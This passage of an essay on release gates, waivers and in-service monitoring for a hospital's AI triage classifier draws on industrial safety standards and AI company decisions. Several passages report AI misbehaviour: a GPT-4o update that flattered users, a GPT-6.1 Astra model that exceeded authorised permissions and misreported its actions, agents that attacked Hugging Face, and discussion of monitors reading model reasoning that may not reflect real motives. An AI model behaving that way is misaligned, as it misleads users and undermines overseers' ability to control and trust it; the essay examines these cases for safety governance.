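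The other objection is that staff will learn to avoid the tests. A team facing a three-week delay has a reason to call a retrained classifier "maintenance", or to split one prompt rewrite into six small edits. Splitting gains little under these rules, because the six edits use up six of the ten allowed before a full re-test. Mislabelling is harder to prevent, since a hash shows that a file changed but not whether the team described the change honestly. Someone outside the team should classify each change, and the random audits should include changes that the team described as trivial.

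Rules can't fully solve this problem if the tests are too burdensome, and Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that they can be. The hospital can reduce the burden by combining several changes into one release, although a failure then takes longer to explain. It can also shorten the list as evidence comes in. If 60 leaflet edits in a row pass their partial re-tests, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such edits cause a failure those tests would detect. It could then run only the sentinel set for those edits. The hospital should start with the broad list because a missing trigger may go unnoticed until a patient is harmed, whereas staff will complain about an unnecessary test.

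## Blocking a release that fails

A re-test protects patients only if a bad result stops the release. The decision usually comes at an awkward moment, when the team has finished its work and someone has announced a date. The hospital should therefore write its release gate as a rule that a program can apply. A version goes live only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Its fingerprint matches that of the version the engineers tested.
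2. Every required test has a result, and every result meets its threshold.
3. No blocking finding is open. A blocking finding is a known problem that the hospital has to resolve before release, such as a missed emergency that nobody can explain.
4. Someone independent of the team has approved the release.
5. That approval has not expired.

A good result on one condition can't make up for a failure on another, as it could in a weighted average. The approval expires because evidence goes out of date. A version that passed in March may be used on a different mix of patients by September, so the hospital might let approvals last three months.

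### The rule as a signed manifest

Eslamimehr states nearly the same rule formally as part of SAGE, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI. Each candidate version has a manifest, a file that lists the evidence for releasing it. Independent security and safety approvers add cryptographic signatures, which show who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The candidate may go live only if

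signature valid AND not expired AND O is empty AND A, M, R, S, X all true AND q ≤ β for every type of risk

O is the list of open blocking findings. The five letters stand for access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval, and each becomes true when someone attests that it is in place. For each type of risk, q is the assessed level and β is the limit.

Eslamimehr proves that a blocked release stays blocked if someone tightens a limit, adds a finding or lets the manifest expire, because a release must meet every condition. The proof doesn't cover loosening a limit or dropping a type of risk from the list, so the signers have to compare the manifest with the limits the board approved. In the formula, the manifest's hash covers the model, prompt, tools and routing, but the hospital's fingerprint also has to cover the leaflets, settings and serving software.

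Eslamimehr checked the release rules on an abstract model with eight states, but only specified the signing and rollback services and did not run them in production. There is no evidence yet of how well this gate would work under pressure from a launch deadline.

### Two automated gates in use

Two studies from 2026 describe simpler gates that have been used in practice. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed an internal marketing assistant for four weeks. Each time engineers merged new code, a program ran the assistant through a set of test conversations. There were 38 runs, with 13 to 133 tests each.

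| Measure | Threshold | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a problem | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Context kept through research conversations | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of replies beat | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
| Answers citing evidence where they should | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promoted a build that met all five thresholds and rejected one that fell below 70% of any threshold. Engineers reviewed any build in between. The gate promoted 36 builds and rejected the first two, both because only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Removing the safety threshold would have left all 38 outcomes the same. The study therefore shows that a gate can catch a serious breakdown, but it doesn't show that this gate can catch a decline in safety.

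Maiorano based the thresholds on how the assistant had performed before the study. It normally completed 92–95% of tasks, for example, so the 80% threshold left room for harder tests. Thresholds set this way detect unusual results, but they don't reflect how much harm a failure would do. At the hospital, a 95% pass mark would allow 100 missed emergencies and five serious harms a year. The 70% rule would be worse, because it would send a build that failed 30% of its safety tests to review instead of rejecting it.

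The runs were also too small to support the 95% figure. Under the hospital's rule, which compares a confidence bound with the limit, none of the 36 promoted builds would have met the safety threshold. Maiorano had two people judge 60 of the test conversations without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate on only 67% of them and the other on 63%. Much of the disagreement arose because the gate fails slow replies, which a reader can't detect from the text. But a language model judge rejected nine of the 40 conversations that the gate had accepted, some because the assistant had invented product features.

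The other study, *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), tested a gate on versions that should fail. Maiorano wrote two faulty prompts for a system that routes customer-support tickets. One removed key safety constraints and the other biased the routing. He ran each prompt on 60 tickets from each of two collections, and the gate blocked all four combinations.

Two of those four were easy to catch because compliance with the safety policy fell from over 90% to zero. At the other extreme, the biased prompt lowered compliance on one collection by about two percentage points, or roughly one ticket in 60, which could easily be chance. A gate that blocks a release over one ticket will also block many harmless changes. The study gives no results for harmless changes, so we can't tell from it how many would be blocked.

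An ordinary prompt revision in the same study made the system faster, but policy compliance fell from about 97% to 89% on one collection and from 96% to 88% on the other. Each figure is based on 600 tickets. On the first collection, the drop matched the one caused by the deliberately biased prompt. Maiorano mainly discusses the revision's effect on speed and routing accuracy. A gate is most needed for changes like this, because nobody meant to make the system less safe.

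The hospital can plant a known failure too, as a proof test of the gate. Every few months, someone could submit a version with the operating point set to 0.7, which misses about 5% of emergencies, and confirm that the gate blocks it.

### Missing results

A missing result should count as a failure, because otherwise a broken test helps a version pass. The readiness harness calculates the overall score as a weighted average of the available measures and reports any that are missing. Suppose a measure carries 20% of the weight, and a version scores 0.3 on it and 0.9 on everything else. The overall score is 0.78, but if that measure fails to run, the score rises to 0.9. Maiorano limits the danger by making policy compliance a separate condition that no score can override. Another measure, answer relevance, produced no result in any run, so the scores did not include it.

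Sometimes only part of a result is missing. For example, ten of the hospital's test messages might return a server error. If the assistant caused the errors, each one counts as a miss, since a real patient's message would not have reached a nurse either. If the test equipment caused them, the engineers can run those ten messages again and keep the other results.

Eslamimehr's own comparison of ten models had large gaps of this kind. Of 840 requests, 46 ended in errors, and automated judges scored only 375 of the 794 answers. Two models had no scores for some types of risk, so Eslamimehr gave them no overall score instead of estimating the missing scores. A release gate should block a model that has no scores for a type of risk.

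### Four misses in 773

Suppose the hospital chose the test plan that allows three misses in 773 emergencies, and version 15 misses four. The gate blocks it. With four misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 1.2%, so the test hasn't shown that the control meets the 1% limit. This is also the answer to the project manager, who will probably object, correctly, that four in 773 is only 0.52%, about half the limit.

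This version should still be blocked, even though it failed narrowly, because the cut-off of three misses already allows for bad luck. A control that really misses 1% of emergencies has a 5% chance of passing with three misses allowed, 11% with four and 22% with five. The hospital can reasonably consider how narrow the failure was when deciding what to do next.

Running the test again with 773 new emergencies would nearly double the chance that a control at the limit passes, from 5% to almost 10%. A second attempt is acceptable only if the hospital planned for it before the first and split the 5% risk between the two attempts. With the risk split and three misses allowed, each attempt needs about 874 emergencies.

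Repeating a test is legitimate when the first one was invalid, for instance because someone changed the routing halfway through. The hospital should list in advance the grounds for cancelling a test and apply them to passes as well as failures. Otherwise, people will look for faults only in tests whose results they didn't like.

While the approved version stays in service, the hospital has several options for version 15:

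- **Repair it.** The engineers read the four missed messages and look for a common cause, such as slang for chest pain. The repaired version needs new test cases and counts as another attempt.
- **Use a larger test next time.** The plan with about 1,940 cases is much less likely to fail a good control, but collecting the cases takes almost a year.
- **Use a more cautious setting.** If the hospital had named 0.2 as a fallback operating point before the test and divided the 5% risk between the two settings, it could use the result for 0.2 from the same 773 cases. The false-alarm limit would still apply, and at 0.2 the control exceeds it, so the hospital would need more nurses and a looser limit that it had agreed beforehand.
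- **Abandon it.** If the old version works well and the new one offers little, this is often the best choice.

### Who may approve

IEC 61508 requires independent people to assess functional safety. For most stages of a system's life, the required degree of independence depends on how bad a failure could be.

| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A person outside the work being assessed |
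| Serious permanent injury or one death | An independent person, or an independent department |
| Several deaths | An independent department, or an independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one applies if the design is complex or new, or if the organisation has little experience with similar systems. A missed heart attack puts the hospital in the second row, and language models are new enough to call for an independent department. The clinical safety office could serve as that department if it reported to the medical director and not to the head of IT. The standard has a separate table for design and development, based on SILs, but the hospital can use this one without claiming a SIL.

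Under the standard, the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The hospital should make a rejection binding unless someone more senior signs a waiver.

IEC 61511 adds an assessment before a process plant starts up, when the hazard is not yet present. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The team checks that earlier recommendations have been resolved, the installed system matches its specification, operating and emergency procedures exist, and staff have been trained. Many of these checks don't involve a measured failure rate. The hospital needs them too, because a classifier that misses only 0.2% of emergencies doesn't help if the night nurses can't log in to the alert screen.

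### Waivers

A waiver is justified when waiting would probably do more harm than releasing. Suppose again that a fault makes the approved version miss 10% of emergencies. Version 15 fixes the fault but has missed four of 773 emergencies in its latest test. About 153 emergencies occur in four weeks. The old version would miss about 15 of them, causing an expected 0.77 serious harms. Even if version 15 misses 1.2%, it would miss about two, causing an expected 0.09. The hospital should release version 15 and keep working on it.

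If the old version missed only 0.4%, the same waiver would be hard to defend, because the hospital would be accepting a possible increase in risk to keep a launch date.

The medical director should sign, after the clinical safety office has given its opinion in writing. Nobody responsible for delivering the project should have that power. The waiver needs to record:

- which condition failed, and the result
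- the expected harm from releasing and from waiting
- a compensating measure, with evidence that it works, such as an evening review in which a nurse catches half of the missed emergencies
- an expiry date, perhaps four weeks away, and what will happen on that date if nobody acts

The last item matters because temporary permissions tend to become permanent. After finding damage to the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches. A manager waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last, in January 1986, when a seal failed and seven people died. The hospital could allow one renewal, signed by the board, and once it expires send all messages to staff until a version passes. A version released under a waiver should never become the approved baseline, because later versions would then be compared with one that failed.

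Some conditions can't sensibly be waived. If the fingerprint doesn't match, nobody knows which version the waiver would cover.

### Staged release and fallback

A version that passes can still fail in ways the test didn't cover, so the hospital should release it to a few patients first. For four weeks, 5% of patients might use the new version while nurses read all of their messages, about 140 a day. About eight messages over the four weeks would be emergencies. If a fault made the control miss 30% of emergencies, the nurses would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the control missed only 2%, the chance would be 15%. A staged release is therefore likely to reveal a large fault, but it can't replace the acceptance test.

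The hospital must also be able to restore the last approved version. This may be impossible if the supplier has retired the old model or the new version has changed the format of stored conversations. Eslamimehr therefore makes a working rollback a condition for release. The SAGE procedure checks the hash of the version to be restored, lets actions in progress finish, switches the traffic and signs a record. The hospital should rehearse these steps before each major release. If there is no safe version to restore, staff would have to read about 2,700 messages a day, which they could probably manage only briefly.

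SAGE also lets its automatic controller restrict or withdraw a version, but not approve one or change a threshold. Automating withdrawal but not approval makes sense because a needless withdrawal usually causes some inconvenience, while a mistaken approval can injure someone.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

Several well-documented release decisions show how far AI companies' practice is from such a rule. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

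According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update did well in standard tests, and users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no result to weigh against the favourable numbers, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even without a precise measurement.

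Under the hospital's rule, the testers' doubts would have been a blocking finding. Anyone should be able to open such a finding, but only the independent assessor should be able to close it, with written reasons. This will delay some harmless releases, but it is needed alongside numerical thresholds, which cover only the failures that someone thought to measure.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

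In the next case, OpenAI had committed in advance to its Preparedness Framework, which defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

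Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 18 August, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI was under added pressure because its agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved.

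OpenAI's rule for stopping was much clearer than its rule for restarting. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment and tested safeguards, but doesn't specify what results would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the run restarted on 28 August. The company released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. The safeguards may well have been adequate by then, but an outsider couldn't have predicted from the published criteria whether the pause would last two weeks or six months.

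OpenAI did publish one precise rule for a smaller decision. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when unsure is the right default. The rule relies on monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

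### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. The combination is worrying because an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions is hard to catch.

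OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or only delayed it. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) says the company chose not to release it.

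This is much closer to a working gate than the GPT-4o launch was. OpenAI had relevant tests, compared the new version with the old one, and gave up a planned release because of the results. But it did not disclose its threshold or how far the model fell short. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but called for independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove its cause.

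| Decision | Limit fixed beforehand | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-4o's update, April 2025 | None for sycophancy | OpenAI | The model's behaviour, once it was in use |
| Slowing Astra's development, August 2026 | A capability level defined in words, with no published number for resuming | OpenAI | Whether the pause followed the published framework, but not whether the evidence justified restarting |
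| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A "bar" whose value OpenAI did not give | OpenAI | Very little, since neither the limit nor the criteria were public |

### Letting outsiders check the decision

OpenAI made all three decisions itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the last one but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. IEC 61508 would also require an independent organisation for a model that could contribute to very many deaths, since such a model would belong in the bottom row of its table.

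It is difficult to find an outside assessor with enough skilled staff and access to do this within a few weeks, and a weak one could end up approving whatever the company proposes. A company can still make its own decisions easier to check. Before testing, it could publish a hash of its release criteria combined with some random text, which stops anyone from guessing the criteria from the hash. It could then publish the criteria and the random text with the results, so that anyone could confirm it hadn't changed its limits. The model's developers couldn't use the hash to train towards the test.

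A gate at public release also comes too late for some risks. OpenAI's August measures concerned models still in training and testing, before any customer had access. To address this problem, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal minimum wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

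A fixed waiting period is easy for a regulator to verify, and it removes the temptation to cut testing short when a competitor is about to launch. But time alone doesn't show that a model is safe. At the hospital, 60 to 90 days would bring in about 330 to 490 new emergencies, enough for the smallest test plan. If nobody labelled them or set a pass mark, the hospital would learn nothing about its control by waiting. A waiting period needs the same conditions as any other gate, including a pass mark set before it begins and someone with the authority to extend it.

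## Checking the control in service

A control that passed its release test can stop protecting patients even if nobody changes it. The link that carries alerts to the nurses' screen may break without an error message. Patients may report more emergencies than the board assumed, or describe them in new words. Someone may also have made a change that the trigger list didn't catch, such as a supplier's unannounced update. So the hospital has to keep checking the control in use, much as process plants check valves that may not move for years.

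### The industrial proof test

Under IEC 61511, the aim of a proof test is to find hidden failures so that a repair can return the system to an "as new" condition or close to it. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, explain how the test interval affects reliability. Suppose a part fails λ times a year on average and engineers test it every T years. The chance that it has failed by the end of the interval is 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when that number is small. On average, a failure happens halfway through the interval and stays hidden for the other half, so

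average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a shut-off valve with an illustrative rate of 0.016 dangerous failures a year. Engineers can fully close the valve to test it only when the plant shuts down, which happens every four years. The valve's average probability of failing on demand is therefore 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032, or about 3.2%. A full test every year would cut that to 0.8%.

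Plants that can't shut down every year often use partial stroke testing, which moves the valve only part of the way. This reveals a valve that has stuck open, but not one that fails to close completely. In HSE's example, it can reveal failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year, out of the total of 0.016, so its coverage is about 56%. With a partial test every three months and a full test every four years, the average is

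(0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.007 × 4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.015

That is less than half the original figure. But even an hourly partial test would leave it at 0.014, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures that the partial test can't reveal.

Testing a control under realistic conditions can matter more than testing it often. In an example from Process Industry Informer, a partial stroke test detected 60% of dangerous hidden failures. Adding a full stroke raised this to 70%, or to 90% when the full stroke was done under operating conditions. Engineers can't test some parts at all. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* mentions the powder canisters that suppress explosions, which a test would destroy.

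### Planted messages

Some parts of the hospital's control, such as the alert link, behave like the valve. They work until they break and then stay broken until someone notices. The hospital can test the link by submitting an obvious emergency from an invented patient and checking that the alert reaches the nurses' screen. Suppose the link breaks silently twice a year.

| Time between planted messages | Average time a break stays hidden | Emergencies missed a year | Share of all emergencies |
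|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 38 | 1.9% |
| One day | 12 hours | 5.5 | 0.27% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0.01% |

A weekly test would break the 1% limit even with a perfect classifier. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be well below 1, so that testing usually reveals a failure before a real demand occurs. With 2,000 emergencies a year and an hourly test, the product is 0.23. A program can confirm and remove most of the planted test messages, leaving one per shift for a nurse to open.

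Like the acceptance test, a planted message has to take the same route as patients' messages. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, call a proof test imperfect if its conditions, or the way people carry it out, leave some failures hidden. A message planted through a staff test page would be an imperfect test in this sense.

Like partial stroke tests, planted messages show that the chain works, but they reveal little about unfamiliar wording. The industrial formula doesn't apply to the classifier itself. Software does not wear out, as FDA guidance points out, so the chance of a miss doesn't grow with the time since the last test. A test also can't restore the classifier to an earlier, better condition. If the classifier's fingerprint still matches, rerunning last year's test messages will give the same results, so the hospital needs new messages to learn more.

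### Finding the emergencies that the control missed

At a 1% miss rate, about 988,000 messages a year raise no alert, and 20 of them describe emergencies. A nurse who read 1,000 of these messages at random each month would find a missed emergency about once every four years.

Reading the messages that scored just below the operating point is far more efficient. In the earlier example, about 20,000 messages a year score between 0.2 and 0.3, including ten of the 20 missed emergencies. Reading them all means 55 a day, which takes a little under an hour at a minute each. The other ten emergencies scored below 0.2, and an audit guided by the classifier's scores will rarely find them, because the scores are most wrong for those messages.

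The hospital therefore needs a way to find misses that doesn't depend on the control. Each day, it could list the patients admitted with a serious acute illness and have a nurse read any message they sent in the previous three days. This would find a missed heart attack whatever score the message received. It would not find patients who went to another hospital or recovered at home, and it would find the others only after they might have been harmed. Complaints are a poor substitute because a seriously ill patient may never make one.

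*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of high-quality reference data among the main barriers to monitoring. After deployment, correct labels often arrive late, cost too much or never become available.

### How long a doubling goes unnoticed

Two thousand emergencies a year is about 167 a month, so a 1% miss rate produces fewer than two misses a month. An ordinary control chart plots the monthly count of misses and signals when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, which here means six or more misses. At a 1% miss rate, chance alone would trigger a signal about once in 11 years. But if the miss rate doubled to 2%, the chart would take more than eight months on average to signal, even if the hospital found every miss.

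*SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends other charts when counts are this low. One plots the number of opportunities between events, here the number of emergencies from one miss to the next. Another, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, tracks a running score. The hospital could add 1 for each emergency the control missed and subtract 1/68 for each one it caught, never letting the score fall below zero. If the chart signals when the score reaches 6, false alarms are about as rare as on the monthly chart, but it takes just over five months on average to detect a doubling of the miss rate. By then the control has missed about 17 emergencies, roughly twice as many as it would have at a 1% miss rate.

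The delay depends heavily on how many misses the hospital finds. If admissions reveal only 60% of them, a CUSUM chart with the same false-signal rate takes more than seven months to signal. Accepting a false signal every three years instead of every 11 would shorten the original delay to about three and a half months, which seems worthwhile because investigating a false signal takes little effort. The CUSUM chart would detect a large fault much sooner, in about two weeks if the miss rate jumped to 10%.

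Monitoring is good at finding breakdowns but poor at finding small declines, so it can't replace the acceptance test. The number of false alarms can reveal a change sooner. There are about 830 a month, enough for a 10% rise to show within a month or two. A rise or fall may mean that the messages or the classifier have changed.

### Indicators tied to the safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires companies to monitor safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measurement paired with a threshold, which must support a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's 1% rate of missed pedestrians is not an indicator until someone decides what rate the rest of the car can tolerate. If the measurement crosses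 the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its safety case.

One bad event does not necessarily cross the threshold. If a company allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, it has to check the whole fleet's record to judge whether an incident fits that rate or is part of a trend. The hospital should treat a single missed emergency the same way.

The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading ones, which give earlier warning. Relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable under UL 4600, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The hospital's list might look like this:

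| Claim | Type | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reach the nurses | Leading | A planted message fails to arrive |
| Nurses open alerts in time | Leading | More than five of a month's 1,000 alerts wait over ten minutes |
| False alarms stay manageable | Leading | The monthly average exceeds 30 a day |
| About 2,000 emergencies arrive each year | Leading | Nurses confirm 206 or more in a month |
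| The control misses at most 1% of them | Lagging | The CUSUM score reaches 6 |
| About 5% of misses end in serious harm | Lagging | Three serious harms occur within a year |

The fourth row matters because the 1% limit assumed 2,000 emergencies a year. If emergencies rose to 3,000 a year, or 250 a month, the limit would fall to 0.67%, and the nurses' count would almost certainly show the increase in the first month. The 5% share of misses that cause serious harm is much harder to check. Even if the true share were 10%, there would be a 39% chance of seeing no more than one serious harm among a year's 20 misses. The hospital has to pool several years of case reviews to estimate that share with useful precision.

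An indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim behind it is false. Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for harm that occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. If an admission reveals a missed emergency that no leading indicator predicted, the hospital should check whether another indicator would have predicted it.

Many organisations lack a starting point for such a list. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners want performance baselines, and thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review or correction. The NIST report groups monitoring into six categories (functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts) but recommends no values. An organisation that set an acceptance threshold before release has much of what it needs for the first category. It still has to decide how to respond to an anomaly, and one workshop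 participant said it was unclear what the plan is when someone detects one.

### Drift in the control and drift in its surroundings

The right response depends on whether the system or its environment has changed. Under *ARC-2*, a proposal for governing autonomous robots (Eide and Holt, 2026), the operator restricts, re-evaluates or suspends a robot if its own behaviour moves too far from its certified baseline. If the environment has gradually drifted instead, the baseline is no longer a fair comparison, so the operator recertifies the robot for the new conditions or revises the conditions it may work in.

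The hospital can usually tell whether the control itself has changed by running stored messages through the live version and comparing the new scores with the saved ones. If the scores match but misses in live use are rising, the incoming messages or the nurses' handling of alerts has probably changed. If the scores differ, the control has changed, even if nobody recorded an edit.

Eide and Holt would not cut a robot's authority for gradual environmental drift alone. The hospital should be more cautious, because a patient is equally at risk whether the system or its environment has drifted. It should therefore keep its rule of sending an untested group's messages to nurses. Eide and Holt also acknowledge that they have not validated ARC-2 empirically and have no data for setting its trigger levels.

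### Responses and time limits

The hospital can prepare four responses and set a time limit for each before it needs them.

| Response | Signal | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One missed emergency, or an unusual number of false alarms | A clinician and an engineer look for a cause while the service continues | One working day |
| Restrict | The CUSUM chart signals, or several misses share a cause | Nurses read all messages of the affected kind, or engineers lower the operating point | Four hours |
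| Revert | Engineers trace the fault to a recent change | Engineers restore the approved baseline | One hour |
| Stop | Planted messages fail to arrive, or nobody can explain a changed fingerprint | Automatic replies stop and staff read every message | 30 minutes |

Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of responses for users of UL 4600, from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet. Stopping can itself be dangerous. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. They want it to reach a safe position before it stops. For the hospital, a safe stop requires enough staff to take over the messages.

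Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity, so up to an hour can pass before the pause. At the hospital, a control that failed completely for an hour would miss about 0.2 emergencies on average, so a similar limit would be reasonable there. An AI agent that can run code might do far more damage in an hour.

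The clock also starts only once the monitoring flags something. Part of OpenAI's monitoring reads the model's written reasoning, and Fortune notes research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations. To limit the computing power needed, small detectors check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. It did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power the monitoring uses overall.

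A suspended system also needs a defined process for returning to service. Eide and Holt warn that operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection. They propose a period in which people confirm every consequential action, then a supervised trial and an audit before full use resumes.

*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed a partly similar sequence with a long-running internal model. Monitored use had revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then replayed a small set of past cases, found that the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions, and restored limited access. The replay was worth doing, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because engineers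 had designed the controls with those incidents in mind.

### Emergency fixes

Sometimes a repair has to go live before the full re-test, and restoring the baseline won't help because it has the same gap. Suppose patients start using a nickname for a new street drug, and two overdoses go unnoticed in a week. Retraining the classifier might fix this, but might also make it miss phrases it used to catch.

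A safer first step is a fixed rule that sends every message containing the nickname to a nurse. The rule can only add alerts, so it can't make the classifier miss anything new. It could still overload the nurses with false alarms, but engineers can check that within an hour by running the rule on last month's 83,000 messages. If it flags 60 ordinary messages, or two a day, the daily total rises from about 27 to 29, still within the limit of 30. The engineers also run the sentinel set to check for mistakes in installing the rule.

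A fix that removes alerts needs much more care. If a fault sends the nurses hundreds of copies of appointment confirmations, an engineer may want to suppress every message that looks like one, but this could also hide a patient's reply to a confirmation, such as "can't come, chest pain". Until the full re-test is complete, a nurse should read the suppressed messages in a separate queue, where they don't delay urgent alerts.

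FDA guidance warns that because software is easy to change, people may think its problems are easy to correct. An emergency fix therefore needs a waiver, like any other release without a full test, and nurses should read a larger sample of messages while the waiver is in force. If the waiver expires before the re-test is complete, the affected messages should go to staff, because removing the fix would bring back the original fault.
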